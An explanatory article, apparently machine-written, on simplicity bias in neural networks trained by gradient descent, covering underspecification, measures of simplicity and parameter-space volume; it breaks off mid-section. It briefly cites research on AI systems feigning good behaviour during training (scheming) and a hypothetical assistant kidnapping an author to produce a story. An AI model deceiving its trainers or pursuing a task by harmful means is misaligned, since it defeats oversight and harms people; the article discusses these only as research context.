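# Simplicity bias of gradient descent: which of several algorithms a trained network learns

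## Why training data do not settle which algorithm is learned

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to find a simple solution when several solutions fit its training data equally well. In machine learning, the term mostly refers to this tendency in neural networks trained by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to fit its data. A large network can represent an enormous number of solutions to any one task. Many of them would give absurd outputs on new inputs, yet trained networks often handle new inputs sensibly, and a bias towards simplicity is one popular explanation. If this bias exists, it would also help predict what a network does in conditions unlike its training, where solutions that matched on every training example can give different outputs.

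A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Numbers go in (the brightness of pixels, say, or codes for words), and the formula multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, bends the sums with some simple nonlinear operation and repeats this over several layers until an output comes out. The multipliers, together with some constants that the formula adds along the way, are the network's weights, or parameters. Large networks have billions of them and nobody sets them by hand. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a collection of examples, and leaves a computer to make it small. Gradient descent does so in little steps. At each step the computer works out how steeply the loss $L$ rises or falls as each weight $w$ changes, and moves the weight a short way downhill:

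$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and a single number, the random seed, usually determines both. A network fits its training data when its loss on them is close to zero or, more loosely, when it gives the right answer on nearly every training example.

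*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a search for weights that score well on an objective. The score depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, not on how it computes them or what it would output for other inputs.

### Four rules that fit two examples

Suppose the inputs are pairs of bits, and the training data contain only two of the four possible pairs, 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1. Four rules fit these data, because a rule can give either label to each of the unseen pairs, 01 and 10. One rule copies the first bit, and another copies the second. The other two are AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1, and OR, which gives 1 when at least one bit is 1.

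| Input | Training label | First bit | Second bit | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More copies of 00 and 11 would not help, and neither would a standard test set. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes in-distribution generalisation, to new examples from the same distribution as the training set, from out-of-distribution generalisation, to examples from a different distribution. Standard test sets are in-distribution, so in the two-bit world they contain only more 00s and 11s, and all four rules score 100% on them.

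Only 01 and 10 can reveal a difference. They are separating inputs, which means that two procedures that agree on the training data give different answers on them. One separating input may not be enough to identify the rule, since 01 separates "first bit" from "second bit" but not "first bit" from AND. Identifying the rule here takes both. Real experiments also use separating inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), for example, strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting separate networks that compare the counts from networks that check the nesting.

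The ambiguity does not shrink much in bigger problems. With $n$ input bits there are $2^n$ possible inputs, and $2^{2^n-m}$ Boolean functions fit $m$ different training examples. Ten bits give 1,024 inputs, so a training set with 1,000 of them still leaves $2^{24}$ functions that fit, about 17 million.

A trained network will still give an answer on 01, and whatever determines which answer it gives is called its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A learner needs such a basis. Two of the four rules in the table output 0 on 01 and the other two output 1, so a learner that treated all four as equally likely could only guess.

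The choice can be worked out by hand in a very small network. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where anything above one half counts as label 1, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the two training examples. On 00 the output is $b$, so that example adds nothing to the gradient for $w_1$ or $w_2$. On 11 the output is $w_1 + w_2 + b$, so the gradient is the same for both weights. Every step therefore changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value.

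Suppose training starts at $w_1 = 0.3$, $w_2 = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step changes these values to 0.36, 0.16 and 0.06, and they eventually settle at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, where the loss is zero. The network then outputs 0.6 on input 10 and 0.4 on input 01, so it has learned "first bit". With the two starting weights swapped, the same training on the same data produces "second bit".

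The network never learns AND or OR. Zero loss requires $b = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so the outputs on 01 and 10 add up to 1 and, unless they tie, exactly one of them exceeds one half. The form of the network and the loss rule out two candidates, and chance differences in the starting weights decide between the other two. Both influences are inductive biases by the definition above, but neither is easily described as a preference for simplicity.

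### Weights, functions and algorithms

The rules in the table are functions, meaning complete mappings from inputs to outputs, whatever steps produce them. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, and they can do so by different algorithms (sequences of steps).

Much of the variation in weights is idle. A single neuron that computes $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives AND on bits. Double everything inside the bracket and halve the result, and the weights have changed while every output is as before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) has the general form: for a neuron with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$, constant $b$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}$, the change

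$$(\mathbf{w}, b, \mathbf{a}) \mapsto (\alpha\mathbf{w}, \alpha b, \alpha^{-1}\mathbf{a}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

leaves the function alone whenever the nonlinear operation $\sigma$ satisfies $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$, as $\max(0, z)$ does. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary too. Ten different neurons can stand in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same outputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many more such symmetries, including some in the attention layers of modern language models.

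Different algorithms can compute the same function. One way to compute AND of two bits is to add them and check whether the total exceeds 1. Another is to check the first bit, output 0 if it is 0, and otherwise copy the second. A third is to compute OR and XOR (which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1) and subtract XOR from OR. All three output 0, 0, 0, 1 on the four possible inputs, so someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which algorithm is running, even after testing every input.

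Two algorithms that compute the same function on bits can compute different functions on a wider range of inputs, which is much of the reason to care which algorithm a network learns. For example, the neuron $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ adds its inputs and then applies a threshold, while the two-neuron network $\max(0, x_2) - \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$ compares its inputs and returns the smaller one. Both compute AND on bits. When both inputs are one half, however, the adding network outputs 0 and the comparing network outputs one half.

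Another reason is that some properties of a system depend on its internal workings rather than its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of whether a system is an optimiser, meaning that it internally searches for outputs that score well on some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search.

Larger tasks can also be solved by several algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and built each into a hundred transformers (the type of network behind current language models). All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva then compared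 the networks' internal activity, using a score that is high when two networks' internal representations are about as similar as those of two networks running the same procedure. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another, while sorting and counting procedures averaged 0.01, a difference that accuracy alone did not show.

Those networks had their algorithms put in by hand, but gradient descent also produces such differences. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, do this with one internal circuit and the Pythia family of models with a different one. Sun and Toneva's score was also much lower between the two families (0.13 on average) than within them (0.73 and 0.92).

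Looking inside a network may still not settle which algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. For XOR they counted 56 different formulas made from AND, OR and negation. They then tried to match the steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons in one trained network. To test each match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. The outputs agreed every time for both algorithms. The same network contained 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR on their own, and most of these could be interpreted as logic gates in many ways. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not single one out.

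It is hard to know how far this applies to large networks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks at once, which is closer to how people use networks, but the number rose steeply with network size. The test may also be too lenient. Either way, a good match between a network and an algorithm is not enough to show that the network has learned that algorithm.

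### The same training with a different seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed that real networks trained on real data face choices like the one between "first bit" and "second bit", two functions that can in principle be told apart by behaviour. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Retraining with a new random seed could leave test accuracy unchanged but alter behaviour elsewhere. In the 2020 version of the paper, they trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the seed. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. The spread was roughly ten times as wide on some kinds of artificially corrupted photograph. They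 found similar problems in medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

The problem is older than neural networks, and D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people one patient infects per day and $D$ is the length of the illness in days. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%. More data from the early weeks would hardly help to tell them apart.

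D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which conditions change so much that the best predictor in training is wrong in use. In an underspecified pipeline, several predictors do equally well in training and some of them would also work well in use, but nothing in the pipeline selects those.

The widest gap comes from a language task. McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, and trained a hundred copies further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On test examples similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which attending to grammar and following a crude rule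 give different answers. The rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so by this rule "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

Sometimes the outcomes fall into separate clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. Larger models landed in the successful group more often. Variation between seeds also has practical consequences in medicine. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model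 Superiority* (2025) includes it in statistical comparisons of medical-imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

Training favoured the word-matching rule, by an amount that varied with the seed, so the choice was not pure chance. Over all the pairs in which that rule gives the wrong answer, the hundred copies of BERT scored from 5% to 55%, rather than spreading evenly around the guessing rate. The word-matching rule ignores word order, and in that respect it looks like the simpler of the two candidates.

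Gradient descent may tend to produce the simplest candidate. Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every training method to have some bias of this kind. Testing the idea requires deciding which candidate is simplest, which is difficult even for the two-bit table. "First bit" ignores half of the input, while AND uses both bits but treats them alike and outputs 0 in three of the four cases. Which is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured.

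## What "simplest" can mean

Some measures of simplicity score a function, and others score a procedure for computing it. Two procedures that compute the same function get the same score on any measure of functions, so such a measure cannot explain why a network learned one rather than the other. There is also no standard measure of a function's simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several used in research on neural networks and notes that they are not equivalent.

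### Program length

The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply the same idea to functions:

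$$K_U(f) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ computes } f \text{ on machine } U\,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language.

No method can compute $K$ in general. Any working program gives an upper bound, but proving that nothing shorter works requires knowing whether shorter programs that are still running will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which has no general solution.

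The choice of language matters only up to a constant. A programmer can write an interpreter on machine $U$ for the language of another machine $V$, and every program for $V$ then runs on $U$ with the interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long,

$$K_U(f) \le K_V(f) + c \quad \text{for every } f$$

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, with its own constant. Together, the two inequalities are known as the invariance theorem. The constants do not depend on $f$, so they become negligible for functions whose shortest programs are very long. Two languages can rank a pair of functions in opposite orders only when the difference between the functions' shortest program lengths is smaller than the combined length of the two interpreters. If each interpreter is 5,000 bits long, a difference of 20,000 bits in one language guarantees the same ranking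 in the other, but the ranking might be reversed if the difference is only 180 bits.

For rules as small as those in the two-bit table, the theorem therefore doesn't determine which is simpler. One language could have a one-symbol command for AND and need a long program to copy an input, while another could do the reverse. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that once a sequence is given, one can choose two machines that differ on it by as much as one likes. The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* gives an everyday example. A very capable voice assistant asked for a story could copy one from the internet, or kidnap an author and force them to write one. Copying seems simpler when the instructions are spelled out, because they are shorter. But in the language the assistant interprets, "tell me a story" could stand for either plan, so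 the two would have descriptions of the same length.

Defenders of the measure respond with an argument they developed for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that placing a large body of prior knowledge before the data makes every sequence long. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) replies that predictions made with different machines are guaranteed to converge only under the ideal method, which no computer can run, and not under computable approximations. Gradient descent is a computable method, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

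### Smoothness, circuits and running time

Smoothness measures, such as sensitivity, depend only on how a function's output varies with its input. For continuous inputs, researchers measure sensitivity with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For binary inputs, the sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and averaging this number over all inputs gives a score for the whole function.

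"Simplest" can also mean lowest in frequency. Many functions can be written as a sum of waves, and a function is simple in this sense if slow waves make up most of it. For functions of bits, the waves are parities, each of which indicates whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is odd. A parity's frequency is the number of positions in its set. If outputs are written as +1 and −1 and each wave is weighted by the square of its amplitude, a function's average frequency equals its average sensitivity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses a related measure, the degree of a polynomial that represents the function. A straight line has degree 1, and more strongly nonlinear functions have higher degrees.

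Circuit size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that computes a function. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) extends this measure to functions of real numbers by using the smallest circuit that approximates the function within a given error. Circuit size is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but no known method of computing it is much faster than trying every circuit. Running time is the number of steps a procedure takes on an input. It is a property of the procedure, so two procedures that compute the same function can have vastly different running times.

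These measures disagree even about "first bit" and AND, the two rules that the two-bit table left unranked:

| Measure | First bit | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gates needed | 0 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Highest sensitivity at any input | 1 | 2 |
| Polynomial degree | 1 ($x_1$) | 2 ($x_1x_2$) |
| Entries in a list of the inputs that give 1 | 2 | 1 |

"First bit" is simpler than AND on three rows, and the two tie on average sensitivity. AND is simpler if you describe a rule by listing its exceptions to a default answer of 0.

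These measures disagree more as the problem grows. The parity of 20 bits has a very short program, which reads the bits in turn and flips its answer at every 1. But flipping any input bit changes the output, so parity has a sensitivity of 20, the highest possible. A function that assigns outputs to the same inputs by coin toss has an average sensitivity of about 10, yet its shortest program is typically about a million bits long. Parity is therefore far simpler than the random function by program length, but less simple by smoothness. Jacot calls computability and smoothness essentially "orthogonal" in high dimensions. A step function, for example, is trivial to compute but jumps abruptly.

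Length and running time conflict even when the function is fixed. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number below $2^{20}$ is prime. The Python expression `n>1 and all(n%d for d in range(2,n))` does this by exhaustive search in 36 characters, or 288 bits at eight bits per character. It tries every smaller number as a divisor, so for the prime 1,048,573 it performs more than a million divisions. A lookup table stores one bit for each possible input, 1,048,576 bits in all, which makes it about 3,600 times longer than the search, but it is up to a million times faster because it answers after reading one bit.

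Both procedures compute the same function on these inputs, so Kolmogorov complexity, sensitivity and frequency are the same for both. Shaw and colleagues describe a version of Kolmogorov complexity that considers only programs within a limit on time and memory, and a tight time limit would exclude the search. A direct translation of the search into a circuit would also be large, because circuits have no loops and each of the million divisions needs separate gates. For this reason, Jacot expects circuit size to be a poor substitute for program length when a program's running time is much greater than its length.

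### The cost in parameters

An ordinary network also passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run a long loop in a single pass, even if the loop's code is short. This is one reason to doubt that code length is the right measure of simplicity for networks. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced systems might feign good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two notions of simplicity that others had treated as one. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network itself uses to encode the algorithm.

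Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity, partly because it avoids an arbitrary choice of language and partly because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other work, which should improve the network's score. This is a reason to expect gradient descent to favour simple algorithms, whereas how an algorithm would look in Python has no effect on training. Carlsmith doesn't specify exactly how to count the parameters.

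Under some conditions the two notions are mathematically related. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For a function $f$ with a long shortest program, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

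where $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ adds up the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power $p$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If every weight is 0 or $\pm\delta$, the left side is just the number of non-zero weights. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight also carries information through its position in the network. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need very roughly 50,000 non-zero weights. Jacot has a similar result for residual networks, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Minimising a certain weighted sum of their parameters yields a circuit at most about the square of the smallest possible size, so a minimum of 100 gates could become 10,000.

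Both results concern the best weights that exist, and Musat states that the theorem leaves training dynamics aside. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows how far trained weights can be from the best ones. They trained transformers to compute parity, with an objective that added the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. They also built a solution by hand, using a program that translates code into weights. The hand-built network took about 870 bits to describe and was right on every test sequence, including those unlike the training data. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network that also fitted all the training examples, but it took 2.8 million bits to describe and scored only 60.4% on the unfamiliar sequences. Gradient descent missed a solution more than 3,000 times shorter, even though the objective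 favoured short descriptions. Shaw and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimisation. In a smaller test, they found that the part of the objective that encodes weights efficiently by grouping similar values had collapsed to a single group.

### Weighing a rule against its errors

Shaw and colleagues' objective belongs to a family that goes back to the 1970s, the minimum description length principle. It also covers rules that do not fit the data perfectly. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a dataset, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule $h$ and then whatever the receiver needs to recover the labels from it. The total is

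$$L(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the rule in an agreed code and $p_h(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label of example $i$. The logarithm comes from coding theory, in which an outcome with probability 1/8 ideally costs three bits. This two-part description length therefore scores a rule together with a dataset.

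The receiver must be able to decode the code for rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states this condition as $\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$, which implies that at most $2^k$ rules can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. Giving one rule a short description therefore leaves fewer short descriptions for the others.

Take a shortcut that costs 20 bits and errs on 5% of examples, and a full rule that costs 200 bits and never errs. If the shortcut gives its answer a probability of 95%, each correct answer costs $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.074$ bits and each error costs $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.32$ bits. The average per example is

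$$0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

After $N$ examples, the shortcut has used $20 + 0.286N$ bits, while the full rule still uses 200. With 100 examples, the shortcut uses only 49 bits. The totals are equal at $N = 180/0.286$, or roughly 630 examples, and by 2,000 the shortcut uses 593 bits. If the shortcut were more accurate, the totals would become equal later, at about 2,230 examples for an error rate of 1%.

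If the shortcut never errs on the training data, each example adds zero bits under either rule, so the gap stays at 180 bits however many examples there are. As with the two-bit table, the data could distinguish the rules only if they included inputs on which the rules disagree. Without such inputs, the choice depends entirely on the code used to describe the rules, and a different code could reverse it.

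*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained networks follow this trade-off. The networks had to tell from an image whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The images came from two sources and contained clues besides the digit's shape. In one source low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were swapped. Some images also had a watermark, a random pattern in the last column of pixels, which revealed the source because each source had its own set of patterns.

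In one test, three quarters of the images came from the same source and there were no watermarks. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, and shape always did. A rule that is wrong on a quarter of the examples adds about 0.81 bits per example, so an ideal compressor should use colour on small datasets and switch to shape on larger ones. In the watermark test, the sources were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. But a network that memorised all 100 watermarks could work out which colour scheme applied and predict every label. The compressor should therefore use shape on smaller datasets and switch to memorising the watermarks once the dataset is large enough for that to save more bits than it uses.

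To predict when the switches would happen, Marty and colleagues needed the length of each rule in bits. They made datasets in which only one kind of clue was informative, trained networks on larger and larger portions of each, and recorded how badly each network predicted the next examples. They took the total excess loss before performance levelled off as the rule's description length. This method, called prequential coding, works because the sender and receiver can train identical networks on the labels already sent, so the sender needs bits only for what those networks fail to predict.

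The researchers then trained new networks, with two hidden layers each, on the full images and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled one clue at a time among the test images. Over many variations of the task, the dataset size at which the networks switched clues correlated with the predicted size at 0.976 and was usually close to it. The networks switched at smaller dataset sizes when the colours were noisier and at larger ones when the set of watermarks was larger, as the theory predicts. The main discrepancy was that the networks used a mixture of clues around the switching point, whereas the ideal compressor switches abruptly. In the watermark test, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell, so extra data made the networks rely more on a rule that would fail on images with new watermarks.

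This is good evidence that the trade-off operates in small networks when the clues are cleanly separable. Marty and colleagues kept the task small because estimating description lengths this way requires training a network from scratch at every dataset size. It is unclear whether the fit would be as close for large models.

### Is "simple" just a name for what networks learn?

The word "simple" can become empty if it is defined by probability. Suppose that training produced AND in half of all runs and "first bit" in an eighth of them. Someone could then design a code that gives AND one bit and "first bit" three, and report that training favours short descriptions. One can do the same for any distribution over functions by giving each function $f$ a description of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, which makes the most likely functions the simplest by construction. *Understanding Generalization Requires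 Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this point and observes that "simplicity" seems to be a catch-all for any preference. Carlsmith calls the empty version "trivial simplicity". If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "a man did it" is more probable than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". One can call the first claim simpler for that reason, but the word then adds nothing to the probability.

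Ebtekar and colleagues show how hard it is to do better. Working with remainders after division by 19, they consider a function that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Both $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fit, but they disagree at 0, where $f_2$ gives 9. Family size does not favour $f_1$, because it is one of 361 functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$, and $f_2$ is one of 361 of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Low degree would favour $f_1$, but it is a bad guide to other plain rules, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten. Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, meaning shortness of description for someone who already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title. This definition makes the dependence on a starting point explicit but does not remove it.

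A measure escapes the objection if someone can fix it, and score the candidates with it, before seeing what training produces. Most of the measures above pass, at least for small problems:

| Measure | What it scores | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | A string or function | Only as an upper bound |
| Code length in a fixed language | A written procedure | Yes |
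| Sensitivity, frequency, polynomial degree | A function | Yes |
| Circuit size | A function | Yes, if the function is small |
| Running time | A procedure on given inputs | Yes |
| Two-part description length | A rule together with a dataset | Yes, with a code fixed in advance |
| Parameters used | An algorithm inside a network | Only as an upper bound, from hand-built networks |
| Learning-curve estimate (Marty and colleagues) | A clue, for a given type of network | No |

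Another measure that passes is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of file-compression methods. It counts how many new phrases the compressor needs to reproduce a function's outputs, listed for all inputs in a fixed order. Carlsmith thinks results based on this measure are more substantive than theoretical arguments that would hold for any distribution. Sterkenburg agrees that a match between networks and a popular compressor is interesting, but objects to treating the compressor as a stand-in for some universal simplicity. On that view, the match identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits. Two other measures are tied more closely to the network itself. One is the share of weight settings that compute a function. The other is the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the region of good weights around a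 solution shrinks as the standard for "good" rises.

The learning-curve estimate most clearly fails the test. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that they define a simple model as one that a network learns from few examples, so their study cannot show that networks are biased toward what is simple by some independent standard. But the definition alone does not guarantee their result. They measured how quickly networks learned each clue in isolation and used that to forecast which clue networks would rely on when several were present, and this forecast could have been wrong.

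A claim of simplicity bias has to name its measure before anyone sees what the network learned. Otherwise, even if researchers compute several measures in advance, they can choose the one that fits the result. They could cite the gate count if the network learned "first bit", or the list of exceptions if it learned AND. A claim that names its measure first can turn out false, as it did for the code that Shaw and colleagues used on parity.

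## Simple functions occupy more of parameter space

One explanation of simplicity bias is based on how often a network computes each function when its weights are chosen at random, before any training. Some functions come up much more often than others. A function's parameter-space volume is the share of weight settings, under a stated distribution, that compute it. If simple functions have far more volume than complex ones, even a training method with no bias of its own should usually end at a simple function.

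### Drawing weights at random

The volumes can be calculated exactly for a single neuron. Suppose it outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. About 15% of draws (7 in 48) fit the training examples from the two-bit table, 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1. Of the draws that fit, 2/7 compute "first bit", 2/7 "second bit", 2/7 OR and 1/7 AND. OR has twice the volume of AND, although each needs one gate and they have the same sensitivity. Volume is therefore a separate quantity from gate count and sensitivity, and a network this small shows little sign of a bias towards simple functions.

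The picture changes in larger networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, nearly all of which the network could express. The researchers drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. With equal volumes, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and the function of rank $r$ had a probability close to

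$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws of the weights. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Common functions also tended to have short Boolean formulas and low sensitivity. None of these measures depends on what the network does, so the result is not true by definition. It agrees with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a wide class of input–output maps:

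$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network's design but not on $f$. The idea behind the bound is that anyone who knows the design can list its functions from most to least probable and specify each by its place in the list. A function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first thousand, so its place takes about ten bits to write down. Probable functions therefore have short descriptions, provided the design does too.

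The argument implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it does not prove that networks are biased. The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function can still be rare.

### How strong the bias has to be

Random weights can favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce a complex function most of the time, because there are so many more complex functions. Their number roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity $K$. Suppose the probability of a single function falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$. The total probability of all functions at level $K$ is then proportional to

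$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If $\alpha = 0.9$, a draw is 32 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), found that some ordinary networks are close to the point where the effects cancel. They again used seven-bit inputs, this time in ten-layer networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, as the nonlinearity. Giving the random weights a wider spread weakens the bias in these networks. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but most draws were complex because complex functions are far more numerous.

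The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and performance changed with it. But the spread of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so the experiment changed two things at once. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a further test. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training set. The products predicted the complexity of the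 trained networks well at both spreads, without any information about gradient descent. The researchers still expect gradient descent to contribute biases of its own, and think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from these.

### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Five years earlier, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had compared the two processes function by function. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. A Bayesian sampler, in this setting, draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training set $S$. It produces a function $f$ that fits with probability

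$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the volume of $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total volume of all the functions that fit. The corresponding probability for SGD is the share of training runs that end at $f$.

In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible functions. They trained a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. Networks with randomly drawn parameters would practically never fit all 10,000 images, so for the Bayesian comparison they drew a million samples from an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

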